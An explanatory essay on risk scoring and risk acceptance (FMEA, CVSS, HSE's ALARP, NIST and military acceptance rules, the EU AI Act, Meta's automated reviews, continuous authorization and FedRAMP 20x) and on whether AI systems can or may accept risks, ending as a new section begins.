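# Can AI decide that a risk is tolerable? Risk scoring, risk acceptance and who answers for them

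## Scoring a risk and accepting it

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a product, a workplace or a computer system, how much harm it would do and how likely it is, so that somebody can decide whether to go ahead. Engineers, safety inspectors and security teams have done it for decades with scoring sheets, formulas and debate. Organisations now also give parts of the job to AI, mostly to large language models (AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions), and some let software approve a product, a code change or an action without a person deciding each case. Whether that makes sense depends on which part of the job the software does, because people use "risk assessment" for at least four different activities.

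When a chemical plant stands beside a housing estate, somebody has to set a limit on the risk, which is called *setting the criteria*. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. In *estimating the risk*, engineers study the tanks, the valves and the nearest streets and conclude, say, that such an accident has a chance of one in 20,000 a year. *Comparing* the two figures shows that the plant is within the limit, because one in 20,000 is a smaller chance than one in 5,000. The directors are *accepting the risk* when they keep the plant running, knowing that the chance is not zero and that they will have to answer for it if the tanks explode.

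Much of the standard vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines where each of its stages is difficult to apply to the most capable AI systems. In planning, an organisation sets its risk criteria, which are the limits and trade-offs it will later use to judge the estimated risk. In identification, it finds the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them. In analysis, it determines consequences and likelihood. In evaluation, it compares the result with the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable, and in mitigation it reduces the risk until it is. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

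Evaluation, in this scheme, includes both the comparison and the decision on acceptability. The two usually agree, so people rarely notice the distinction, but they can differ. HSE allows that emergency crews saving lives may have to work briefly at a level of risk that its own framework classes as intolerable. Somebody then decides to go in even though the comparison puts the risk above the limit. A company can also turn down a project whose risk is well within every limit, because the profit is too small to justify even that risk.

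### Failure mode and effects analysis

A risk has two parts, the likelihood that something will cause harm and a measure of that harm. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, says that a risk makes no sense without both. Most scoring methods combine the two into a single number, and the best-known in engineering is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), the US armed forces formalised FMEA in 1949, and it later spread to aerospace, car making and healthcare.

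A team goes through a design part by part and writes down what each part is supposed to do, how it could fail to do it (the failure mode), how that failure would affect the whole product (the effect) and what would lead to it (the cause). Younus and colleagues reproduce a sample row for the motor that raises a car window. The component that holds the motor's carbon brushes bends, so the motor sometimes connects the wrong coils and turns too slowly and weakly. The effect has a severity score of 6 in that row.

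In the traditional version, the team rates three things from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection is how likely the maker's tests and inspections are to miss the fault, so a 10 means they almost certainly would. The team multiplies the three ratings into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000 and starts with the highest. The number measures criticality, which is how much a failure, weakness or component matters when people decide what to deal with first.

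Suppose that a steering joint can come apart on the road. The team gives it 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it hardly ever happens, and 3 for detection because the factory's tests would probably catch it:

9 × 2 × 3 = 54

A piece of interior trim that rattles gets a severity of 3, an occurrence of 6 and the same 3 for detection:

3 × 6 × 3 = 54

So a rare failure that could kill the driver gets the same score as a common one that annoys him. Multiplying the ratings assumes that an occurrence rating a third as high exactly offsets a severity rating three times as high, and nothing about steering joints or trim justifies this. The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has shown that it is three times as bad. One step on the occurrence scale may stand for a tenfold change in frequency. Fifteen of the thousand possible combinations of ratings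 have a product of 54, with severities from 1 to 9.

This matters less if the number only orders a queue, since a sensible engineer will look at the steering joint early whatever its position. It matters a great deal if the company adds a cut-off, for instance that anything under 100 needs no action. Then the same 54 clears the joint and the trim together, and a tool for ranking has turned into a rule for accepting risks. (Some critics go further and argue that the scale has made the value judgement before anyone applies a cut-off.)

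The three ratings are also guesses, so their product is less exact than a score of 54 suggests. Younus and colleagues note that teams often identify failures and causes by brainstorming, which lets in the analysts' own biases, and that the method becomes speculative for new technology with no history of failures. It also tends to miss faults that arise between components rather than inside one.

### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

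Software security has a more formal scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw in a program a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, owns and manages it. The arithmetic is clearest in version 3.1, and *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out that version's weights.

An analyst begins with how easy the flaw is to exploit. An attack that works over a network gets a weight of 0.85, and one that requires touching the machine gets 0.20. An easy attack gets 0.77 and a difficult one 0.44. There are similar weights for whether the attacker needs an account with special rights and whether a user has to be tricked into helping. The exploitability part of the score is 8.22 times the product of these four weights. For the worst case, an easy attack over a network with no account and no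 user's help, that gives:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The other part is impact. The analyst rates the damage to confidentiality (can outsiders read the data?), integrity (can they change it?) and availability (can they stop the system?) as high, low or none, with weights of 0.56, 0.22 and 0. If all three are high and the damage stays within the affected component, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or about 5.9. The two parts add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If only the first answer changes, so that the attacker needs physical access to the machine, the score drops to 6.8.

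Version 4.0 looks the score up in a table of ranked combinations instead of multiplying weights, but it keeps the same scale and central idea. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) explains that the Base group of questions covers properties of a flaw that stay constant over time and across the places where people run the software. A flaw scored 9.8 therefore keeps that score on a hospital's main server and on a spare laptop, whether criminals are using it this week or nobody has ever tried. Exploitability measures how easy an attack would be, not the chance that somebody will attack, so most of the likelihood half of risk is missing. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

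Two further groups of questions adapt the score to a particular setting. Threat questions cover what attackers are doing, and Environmental questions cover how much the affected system matters to the organisation that runs it. If an organisation leaves them blank, the standard uses the most severe values by default (FIRST, 2023). The published score is then a worst case that isn't specific to any organisation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that organisations add the missing information before they set priorities. Even with all of that information, the score is an estimate, and the hospital still has to decide whether it can tolerate the flaw until the weekend, when it can take the server down for repair.

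One reason people want to automate scoring is that human analysts have struggled to keep up. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that the US government's vulnerability database published 40,009 flaws in 2024, over 38% more than the year before, with a team that one count put at 21 people. By the middle of that year, the team had analysed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 flaws that had arrived since February. Human scores can also be inconsistent. In an experiment by Wunder and colleagues, cited by Jafarikhah and colleagues, 68% of participants changed their ratings when they scored the same flaws again.

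### What makes a risk tolerable

Neither method sets a level below which a risk is acceptable. Someone has to set it, and HSE is probably the regulator that has explained most fully how it does so. HSE still relies on its framework from 1988, and the principles have not changed.

The framework divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region the activity has to change or stop whatever its benefits, short of exceptional reasons. In the broadly acceptable region the risk is about as small as those that people ignore in daily life, and the regulator would not usually ask for more, though the duty to take any reasonable precaution remains. Between the two is the tolerable region. People put up with a risk there for the sake of a benefit such as jobs or electricity, and they do so on conditions: someone has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable and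 reviews it from time to time. For the risk that one individual dies in a given year, HSE draws the boundaries here:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The stricter upper limit for the public applies to people on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society".

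These limits came mostly from political rather than technical decisions. HSE based its figure for accidents that kill 50 people on a judgement about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. The Open University likewise teaches that scientists measure risks and that society as a whole determines which are tolerable, with no group privileged by right.

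HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit for workers. Public feeling often counts for more than the limits. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is inside the broadly acceptable region, yet HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government brought in licences for adventure centres, which it normally kept for things like explosives and nuclear plants, even though the historic risk of death was low according to the consultation paper. Software that only compared the estimated risk with the limit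 would have accepted both risks.

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the comparison with these regions as the step after putting a number on the risk. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is also "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That test has no fixed threshold, so the number alone does not determine whether the risk is tolerable.

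The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. As extreme examples, HSE tells its staff that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

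The word "gross" means that a company may have to spend more on a safety measure than its benefit is worth. Suppose that a new valve costs £3 million and would on average prevent one death over the life of the plant. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million for cost-benefit analysis. It explained this figure as an average person's willingness to pay £10 to reduce a risk by one in 100,000, not as the price of anybody's life. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve because it costs three times the value of its benefit. Under ALARP the company must fit it unless three to one counts as gross disproportion. The company also cannot argue that it can't afford the valve, because HSE does not consider a firm's ability to pay.

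HSE has no algorithm for deciding whether a ratio such as three to one is grossly disproportionate. It permits more disproportion as the risk grows, and expects people to argue each case in the light of its circumstances. This is a serious obstacle to automating unusual cases, but most cases are more routine. Inspectors usually check a firm's precautions against recognised good practice, which employers, unions and specialists have already agreed on with the regulator, and software may well do that kind of comparison. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the wider framework.

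A risk that passes all of this can still kill someone. HSE's guide for staff calls this an uncomfortable but inescapable thought, because some risk remains unless the activity stops, and sometimes the harm happens. British law puts the responsibility on the dutyholder, the person or organisation that creates the risk, and the courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. US federal agencies go further in one respect by making a single named official accept the risk of running each computer system.

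### Can a machine do it, and may it?

We can ask whether a machine is able to score a risk or accept it, and whether it is permitted to. The answers may differ for scoring and accepting.

A language model can propose a yearly limit on deaths in a few seconds, and it might be a good one. But the Canvey Island limit got its authority from ministers who answered to Parliament. How much authority, if any, can a model's limit have before people adopt it, and is it acceptable for them to adopt one they have not thought through themselves?

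For estimating risk, the more pressing question is whether a machine can do it well. That depends on how close its scores come to those of careful experts, or to what later happens, and on whether it fails on the rare, severe cases where errors do the most harm. If it scores those cases well too, the next question is whether an organisation may rely on its scores without checking them.

Some comparisons are trivial. A pressure valve that opens at a set point compares a reading with a limit, and nobody minds that it does so unsupervised. But judging gross disproportion involves no set point that could be built into a machine. A machine that made this judgement would be using discretion, which raises the questions of whether it can do so well and who has allowed it to.

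Software can mark a file "approved" and start the pumps. People disagree about whether this counts as accepting a risk, given that no court can fine software or send it to prison. They also disagree about whether those who installed it may substitute its approval for their own.

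## The view that only an accountable person can accept a risk

On the strictest view, software that approves a risk has not accepted it. Either a person has accepted the risk, perhaps without much thought, or nobody has. People who hold this view object only to treating the software's approval as acceptance. They may still let a model find the hazards, estimate the odds and compare them with a limit, and may even agree that it does all this better than an engineer.

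People who hold this view usually argue, in words from a page of IBM training material, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Bonderud's article on IBM's website, *AI decision-making*, credits the sentence to a 1979 IBM training manual.

The evidence for that origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author said it came from internal training in 1979. The same person later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently produced a lot of material that nobody archived. The date therefore depends on a photograph and one person's account, and the credit on IBM's website adds little further evidence.

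In a thread titled *IBM* on the forum Metabunk, people quote text that shows through the photographed sheet. According to this text, a computer has whatever authority its social environment grants it, is responsible for doing what the programmer directed, and has no accountability "whatsoever". A list of "travesties" includes "computer as manager". This looks more like a real workshop handout than a hoax.

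The slogan assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Without that assumption, even if a computer can't answer for a decision, it doesn't follow that it must not make one. One poster in the Metabunk thread objects to this, arguing that whoever delegated authority to the tool is accountable. Defenders of the view therefore have to justify the assumption.

### Answering for the outcome

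Suppose the hospital with the badly flawed server leaves the repair until Saturday. On Friday attackers get in and lock the staff out of patients' records, and a patient dies. If the security director chose to wait, the relatives can ask her why. She has to explain her decision to the board, and perhaps to a court, and she may lose her job.

If software chooses to wait, it can print out its reasons, which may be better than a person's. The hospital can retrain it or switch it off. But the software has no job, savings or freedom to lose, and retraining it is more like repairing a faulty valve than holding someone accountable.

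If accepting a risk means going ahead and answering for it, then something that cannot answer for a risk cannot accept one, but this definition does not explain why one person should do both. One reason is that the prospect of answering for a risk can make people more careful before an accident. A director who knows that she may have to explain herself has a motive to ask beforehand whether the backups work. A developer might reproduce some of this effect by training a model to give great weight to bad outcomes.

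The other reason is harder to address through system design. An insurer can compensate a victim's relatives, but the relatives may also want an explanation from someone who understood the danger, could have decided otherwise and has to live with having been wrong.

This argument is about today's machines. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses what philosophers call artificial moral agents, systems that could tell right from wrong and choose to act accordingly. People could give such a system duties and hold it accountable for neglecting them. The paper treats such systems as unrealistic for now, partly because of the philosopher Kenneth Himma's argument that they would require something like artificial consciousness. If someone did build one, the argument from accountability would no longer exclude it from accepting risks.

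Before US federal agencies switch on a computer system, they follow a procedure that links accepting its risk with answering for it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) gives accountability as the purpose of the step in which a senior official, the authorizing official, decides whether the risk is acceptable. Staff first assemble a package of security plans, test results and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. Software can produce much of the package, and NIST describes full automation as the objective.

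Suppose a tax agency wants to open a new payment system that has a weakness in its login page. In task R-2, somebody works out how much risk the weakness creates. In task R-3, somebody chooses a response, such as repairing the page in March. The authorizing official can do both tasks or leave them to a designated representative. In task R-4, the official must personally decide whether taxpayers may use the system in February with the weakness still there. Acceptance of the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization", and making and signing that decision is the only activity the representative can never take over.

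The text dates from 2018, when nobody was proposing to hand the decision to a language model, so it refers to officials. A very literal reader could argue that its ban on delegating to other officials doesn't cover a program, because a program is not an official.

The rest of the document contradicts that reading. It describes an authorizing official as a senior official or executive with the authority to assume responsibility and accountability for the system, and in federal agencies the role is for "government personnel only". NIST's separate catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, requires authorizing officials to be federal employees. The 2018 framework defines a system's *user* as an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf, so it allows software to fill that role, but it does not extend the role of authorizing official to software.

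So a federal agency may not make a model its authorizing official. But this tells us less about the argument than it seems to. Companies can ignore the framework, since it binds only federal agencies. The catalogue's reason for insisting on federal employees is that authorization is a federal responsibility, which shuts out a human contractor just as firmly as a machine. The rule also leaves open how much of the thinking the official must do. NIST expects the official to review the assessment reports, yet it allows software to analyse the security information and present it in summarised form. An official who reads only the summary, and always agrees with it, has still signed. (The framework also permits "ongoing" authorizations with no expiry date, in which a decision can stand while automated monitoring continues.)

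### The authority to impose a risk

A retired engineer who lives beside a chemical plant might correctly calculate the chance that it will explode, but nobody would think that his competence gives him the authority to order the plant to start. A model that estimated the risk perfectly would lack that authority too, so this argument, unlike most objections to automation, doesn't get weaker as models improve.

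Authority to impose a risk can come from an office, as the ministers' authority did over Canvey Island, or from the people who would be hurt. A climber may accept the risk of a loose rock face for herself, even if she is bad at estimating it, but she can't accept it for the walkers underneath.

The US military has rules that draw on both sources. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further safeguards. There is no number in the definition. Engineers rate how bad an accident could be and how probable it is, and a grid turns each pair of ratings into a level from low to high. An instruction from the Department of Defense (2020) then assigns each level to somebody:

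| Risk level | A possibly fatal accident belongs here if it is | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | likely to happen at some time in an item's life, or more often | The acquisition executive of the service concerned, or of the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | unlikely but possible | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
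| Medium | so unlikely that one can assume it may never happen | The program manager | No |
| Low | (never) | The program manager | No |

The users' representative speaks for the people who will face the hazard. In a test, for instance, the representative is the command responsible for the personnel, equipment and surroundings exposed to the risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for the official to use rank to overrule the representative. Both have to do their part before anyone is exposed, and if later accidents show that the risk is higher than people thought, someone has to accept it again.

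In this scheme, a score only determines who must decide whether to accept a risk, and even a low risk needs the program manager's acceptance. This gives scoring software more power than it might appear to have, because human acceptance doesn't help much if the software sends the risk to the wrong person. If a model rates a deadly hatch as a medium risk when it is a serious one, the program manager can accept it without the agreement of the soldiers' representative.

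The standard also has a category for software that controls dangerous hardware when no one can step in to prevent an accident. So the military will let a machine act by itself, provided that a person accepts the risk. In a May 2026 supplement for one of its test complexes, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to the same standard and requires the complex's commander to approve any high risk.

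van Lier and colleagues look at authority from the side of the people who are exposed. Their subject is robots that go on learning after they leave the factory, so that no designer can foresee everything they will do. They argue that some harmful behaviour will always get through. What makes the remaining risk acceptable, in their account, is that developers have limited it, that somebody can justify it publicly, and that people can revise the assessment later.

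Limiting the risk is mostly an engineering task, but justifying it is not, because a small risk can still be unfair, for instance if it falls entirely on a company's workers. The paper uses Taebi's distinction between a technology that people have accepted and one that is ethically acceptable. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Whether a risk is justified therefore depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress.

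Suppose a warehouse robot injures one packer a year. The owner gets the savings and has the power to accept the risk, but the packers are the ones who get hurt. Whether this arrangement is fair depends on things like whether the packers had a say and whether anyone compensates them, so we could not judge its fairness from a better estimate of the injury rate.

The paper proposes that a group of specialists, practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders decide whether to accept the risk, reject it or say what would have to change first. This would give the people at risk a better chance of being heard than when one official decides. Accountability would be weaker, because it isn't clear who would answer if the group approved a robot that then hurt a child, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for overseeing the process. The federal procedure names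 an accountable official but has no equivalent of the soldiers' representative, and NIST itself warns that authorizing officials may take a narrow or local view.

The argument from authority also has a weakness. It shows that a model has no authority of its own, but not that nobody could give it any. Office-holders delegate all the time, and ministers do not sign every letter sent in their name. If authority comes from an office, it is unclear why the office could not pass some of it to a machine. The IBM page allowed that a computer has whatever authority people grant it. Federal agencies have a rule against delegating risk acceptance. Where there is no such rule, defenders have to rely on the argument from answering, which is that a minister who delegates to a civil servant is still delegating to somebody Parliament can question.

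### The discretion that is left over

The third argument starts from the premise that any set of criteria has gaps. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, and no risk limit required the licensing of adventure centres. In task R-4, the authorizing official has to weigh an agency's mission and reputation against harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, and nobody has set how much weight each should get.

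van Lier and colleagues argue that even a full account of likelihood and severity leaves things out. It matters how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the harm lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and whether many small risks add up to a large one.

Even if somebody wrote all of this into a rule, a case they had not thought of would come up. The paper's example is playground equipment, which designers make safe against falls and sharp edges, but which now sometimes burns children because summers have become hotter. A rule about falls doesn't cover a hot slide, so someone has to decide what to do about it.

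A model could decide too, and quite possibly well. Even then, people can't claim to have approved its answer by approving the limits, because the limits didn't determine that answer. Somebody still has to adopt the answer as their own. The third argument therefore shows only that there is a decision left to own, and the other two are needed to show that the owner must be a person.

The European Union's AI Act has a gap of this kind in its main rule on risk, which covers high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. Under Article 9(5), as van Lier and colleagues summarise it, the provider of such a system must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the residual risk overall, is judged acceptable. The Act does not fully settle what "acceptable" means, and the article does not specify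 who makes the judgement. It could be an engineer, a committee or, as far as the wording goes, another AI system. The provider has to answer for compliance in any case, whereas in a US agency one official both judges the risk and answers for it.

Article 14, on human oversight, fills part of the gap. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

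A person can have the power to override a decision without being the one who makes it. A company could apparently let a high-risk system approve a thousand cases a day, as long as somebody competent could step in. For one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators evidently knew how to require a human decision in each case, but chose not to for most systems. Both articles also concern dangers from AI systems themselves, so they would not affect a model that scores the risks of bridges or software flaws unless that model itself counted as high-risk.

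Neither duty applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how to comply, which may be more specific about who does the judging.

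### When a company answers instead

A good objection to this view is that companies already answer for decisions that no individual took. At a refinery, for example, the gap between inspections of a pipe might grow from six months to eighteen over a decade, as one manager trims a budget, another accepts a default setting in the scheduling software, and a third assumes that somebody else has checked. Nobody decides that eighteen months is safe, but if the pipe bursts, a British court can still fine the company as the dutyholder. If a company can answer for a risk that nobody decided to accept, it can surely answer for one that its software accepted. The company is then the accountable "person", and the software does not need to be one.

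This refutes the claim that a computer's decision must leave nobody to hold accountable. But the refinery is a poor example of accepting a risk. The company is liable for the explosion, but it never accepted the risk of one, and people blame it precisely because nobody there considered the danger. Liability determines who pays after the event, whereas a risk has to be accepted beforehand, by somebody who knows about it and is able to refuse it.

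A fine also changes a company's behavior only through people. Directors may fear for their bonuses, and shareholders may replace the directors. If none of them could have known what the software was approving, the company will treat the fine as an ordinary business expense.

Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, says that if accountability is spread over a whole organisation, "everyone can't end up in jail", and that shared accountability often turns into none. This is one consultant's opinion, and an example in the same article partly counts against it. In April 2024 a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. One could make a case against the company, the regulator or the programmers, but the police arrested the driver, who admitted to looking at a phone when the rules required active supervision.

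So somebody did quickly have to answer for the accident. But people tend to blame whoever was nearest, and the driver had not decided that such a system was safe enough for public roads. Federal agencies and the military avoid at least this problem by naming in advance the person who accepts the risk.

The objector has a stronger argument when people set the rule that the software applies. Suppose a board studies a kind of risk, sets a limit and knowingly tells its software to approve every case below it. The board has considered the danger and could have refused, so its members accepted the risk, although they will never see the individual cases. Someone who insists on an accountable person can agree to this, but will want to know how well the board understood the cases its rule would let through.

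## The view that people can set the limits and machines can apply them

A bank may let its clerks lend up to £5,000 to anyone with a steady salary. The bank accepted some bad debts when it made that rule, and the clerk who checks a payslip does not decide how much risk the bank should run. Many people think of approval software in the same way. In their view, whoever writes an acceptance rule has already accepted every risk that falls under it, and the software only sorts the cases.

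Someone who holds the stricter view can agree with much of this. An authorizing official might satisfy NIST's ban on delegating acceptance by signing the rule personally. The disagreement is about whether one decision can cover thousands of separate cases.

The main reason for wanting machines to apply the limits is the number of decisions to be made. Protti, Meta's privacy chief for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Carroll (2026) writes in *Outpaced*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that one authorizing official in the US military may have only a handful of staff and be responsible for hundreds of systems.

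Numbers like these don't prove the case alone. If Meta had 20,000 reviews a year and gave each one a full working day, about 90 people could do them all, and a company of that size could afford to pay them. But delay can also do harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software faults were still awaiting approval. That is one person's belief about one episode, but a delay could clearly be dangerous when it keeps a faulty version in use.

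### Meta's risk review

Before Meta launches a feature, its reviewers consider whether it could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Privacy reviews have been compulsory since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to current and former employees, and until 2025 people did almost all of the reviewing. In May of that year, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described internal documents outlining a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

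Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team has to meet. The team confirms that it has met them, and launches. Previously, risk assessors had to approve every update before it went out to billions of users. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets one.

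Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise on novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in a live discussion with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had looked at their decisions, worked out which parts they could write down in advance, and had a system apply those parts. In his hypothetical example, people write rules on deleting data, and a new product is checked against them before a final human review. Anything that the automated review flags or doesn't cover goes to a person.

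Some of the critics had worked at Meta. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, and Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive expected more harm because more products would launch faster and with less opposition. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, as long as people checked the systems.

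Writing for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that a model trained on Meta's past reviews would learn Meta's past threshold for approval, including for products that went on to hurt people. This is a serious concern about a model that learns from old decisions, but much less of one about a deletion rule that somebody wrote by hand. Sherman's single example doesn't establish how much of the system uses hand-written rules.

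By March 2026 Meta was publicly promoting the change. Protti describes a system that fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply to a product and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases AI does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Protti says the goal is for manual work to be the fallback, and that people "make the rules" for how the company uses and oversees the AI.

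The two sides agree on several facts. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The 90% figure matches an internal post by Protti, which NPR also saw. Their accounts of the sensitive subjects also largely match. NPR reported that Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman named AI governance and youth protection among the first areas for the new process.

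The accounts disagree about whether a person sees each case before launch. Sherman's example ends with a human review, but on the slide NPR describes, the team confirms its own compliance and goes ahead. Protti writes that experts are "double checking", which could mean they check every case or only a small sample. Neither side offers good evidence about results. Protti claims better outcomes without giving an error rate, and the critics don't identify a feature that hurt anyone after the automated review wrongly cleared it.

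### Approving a pipeline instead of each release

US government agencies have a similar problem with software updates. An authorizing official who accepts a system's risk issues an "authorization to operate" (ATO). A traditional ATO covers the system as it was when assessors examined it, but its developers may want to change it every day. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) quotes NIST's description of an alternative, ongoing authorization, in which continuous monitoring shows whether the risks "remain acceptable over time".

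Efforts to modernise the process began in earnest around 2013, according to Carroll. Continuous authorization made the news in 2018, when Kessel Run, a software unit of the US Air Force, obtained an authorization for its development pipeline that let it release updates without a new authorization for each one. A pipeline is the chain of tools that a change passes through on its way from a programmer to the users. In the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), these tools implement "control gates" and enforce thresholds, with as much automation as possible. For example, the official might agree that a release can go out if it passes its tests and a scan finds no known flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. When a programmer submits a change at noon months later, the tools test and scan it, and by one o'clock they have either released it or returned it to the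 programmer, based on the limits the official already set.

Rise8's *Common Misconceptions*, a guide to these authorizations, points out that a pipeline alone falls far short of an ongoing authorization, and that federal law requires officials to authorize systems. Under the Pentagon's policy (DoD, 2022), a continuous authorization has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required "real time risk posture", but it changes only how the system renews its ATO. Somebody therefore still has to accept the system's risk once, in the ordinary way, before standing conditions replace the periodic decision.

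In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, announced a framework meant to make this normal practice. The framework has five phases, from design to operations, and one of its ten principles is a "constant ATO posture". When a system goes into use, automated monitoring starts and dashboards show threats as they appear. Carroll considers the framework too recent to judge and expects it to help most with software that already runs on approved cloud platforms. She thinks earlier reforms of this kind made updates much faster but did not make the first authorization easier to get.

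#### FedRAMP 20x

Civilian agencies have gone furthest with cloud services, which are software rented over the internet. FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of these services, has created a path called 20x, in which providers demonstrate their security with automated tests instead of long written descriptions. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 providers submitted complete packages in the summer of 2025. FedRAMP (2025) said this was more than its old approval board had processed in its last four years, though that compares applications received with applications processed. In a second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what would count as failing a test and an independent assessor had read the tests' code, which means that people spent their effort on checking the rule.

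The path opened to all providers in the summer of 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the accompanying rules compulsory for everyone from January 2027. The most relevant ones concern what happens when a provider changes a service that agencies are already using. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides significant changes into four types:

| Type of change | Example | When the provider must tell agencies |
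|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules | Never |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval | Within 10 working days after finishing |
| Transformative | Starting to train AI on federal customers' data | 30 working days before starting, again 10 days before, and afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | The provider needs a new assessment first |

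FedRAMP's rules cover routine changes that can affect security and often happen with no human involvement. The provider decides each change's type and must keep records of how it decided, which FedRAMP can demand to see. Each formal notice must name the person who approved the change.

FedRAMP (2026) still requires every agency to issue its own authorization to operate (ATO) before it uses a certified service. But under the pilot version of FedRAMP's change rules, *Significant Change Notifications*, providers can make most significant changes without the government's advance approval, and authorizing officials are "expected to account for the risk" of this. An official who signs an ATO is therefore also accepting future changes, most of which nobody in the agency will examine beforehand. FedRAMP (2026) denies that this allows "random change", because providers must still manage their changes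 strictly and communicate them carefully.

#### CSET's proposals

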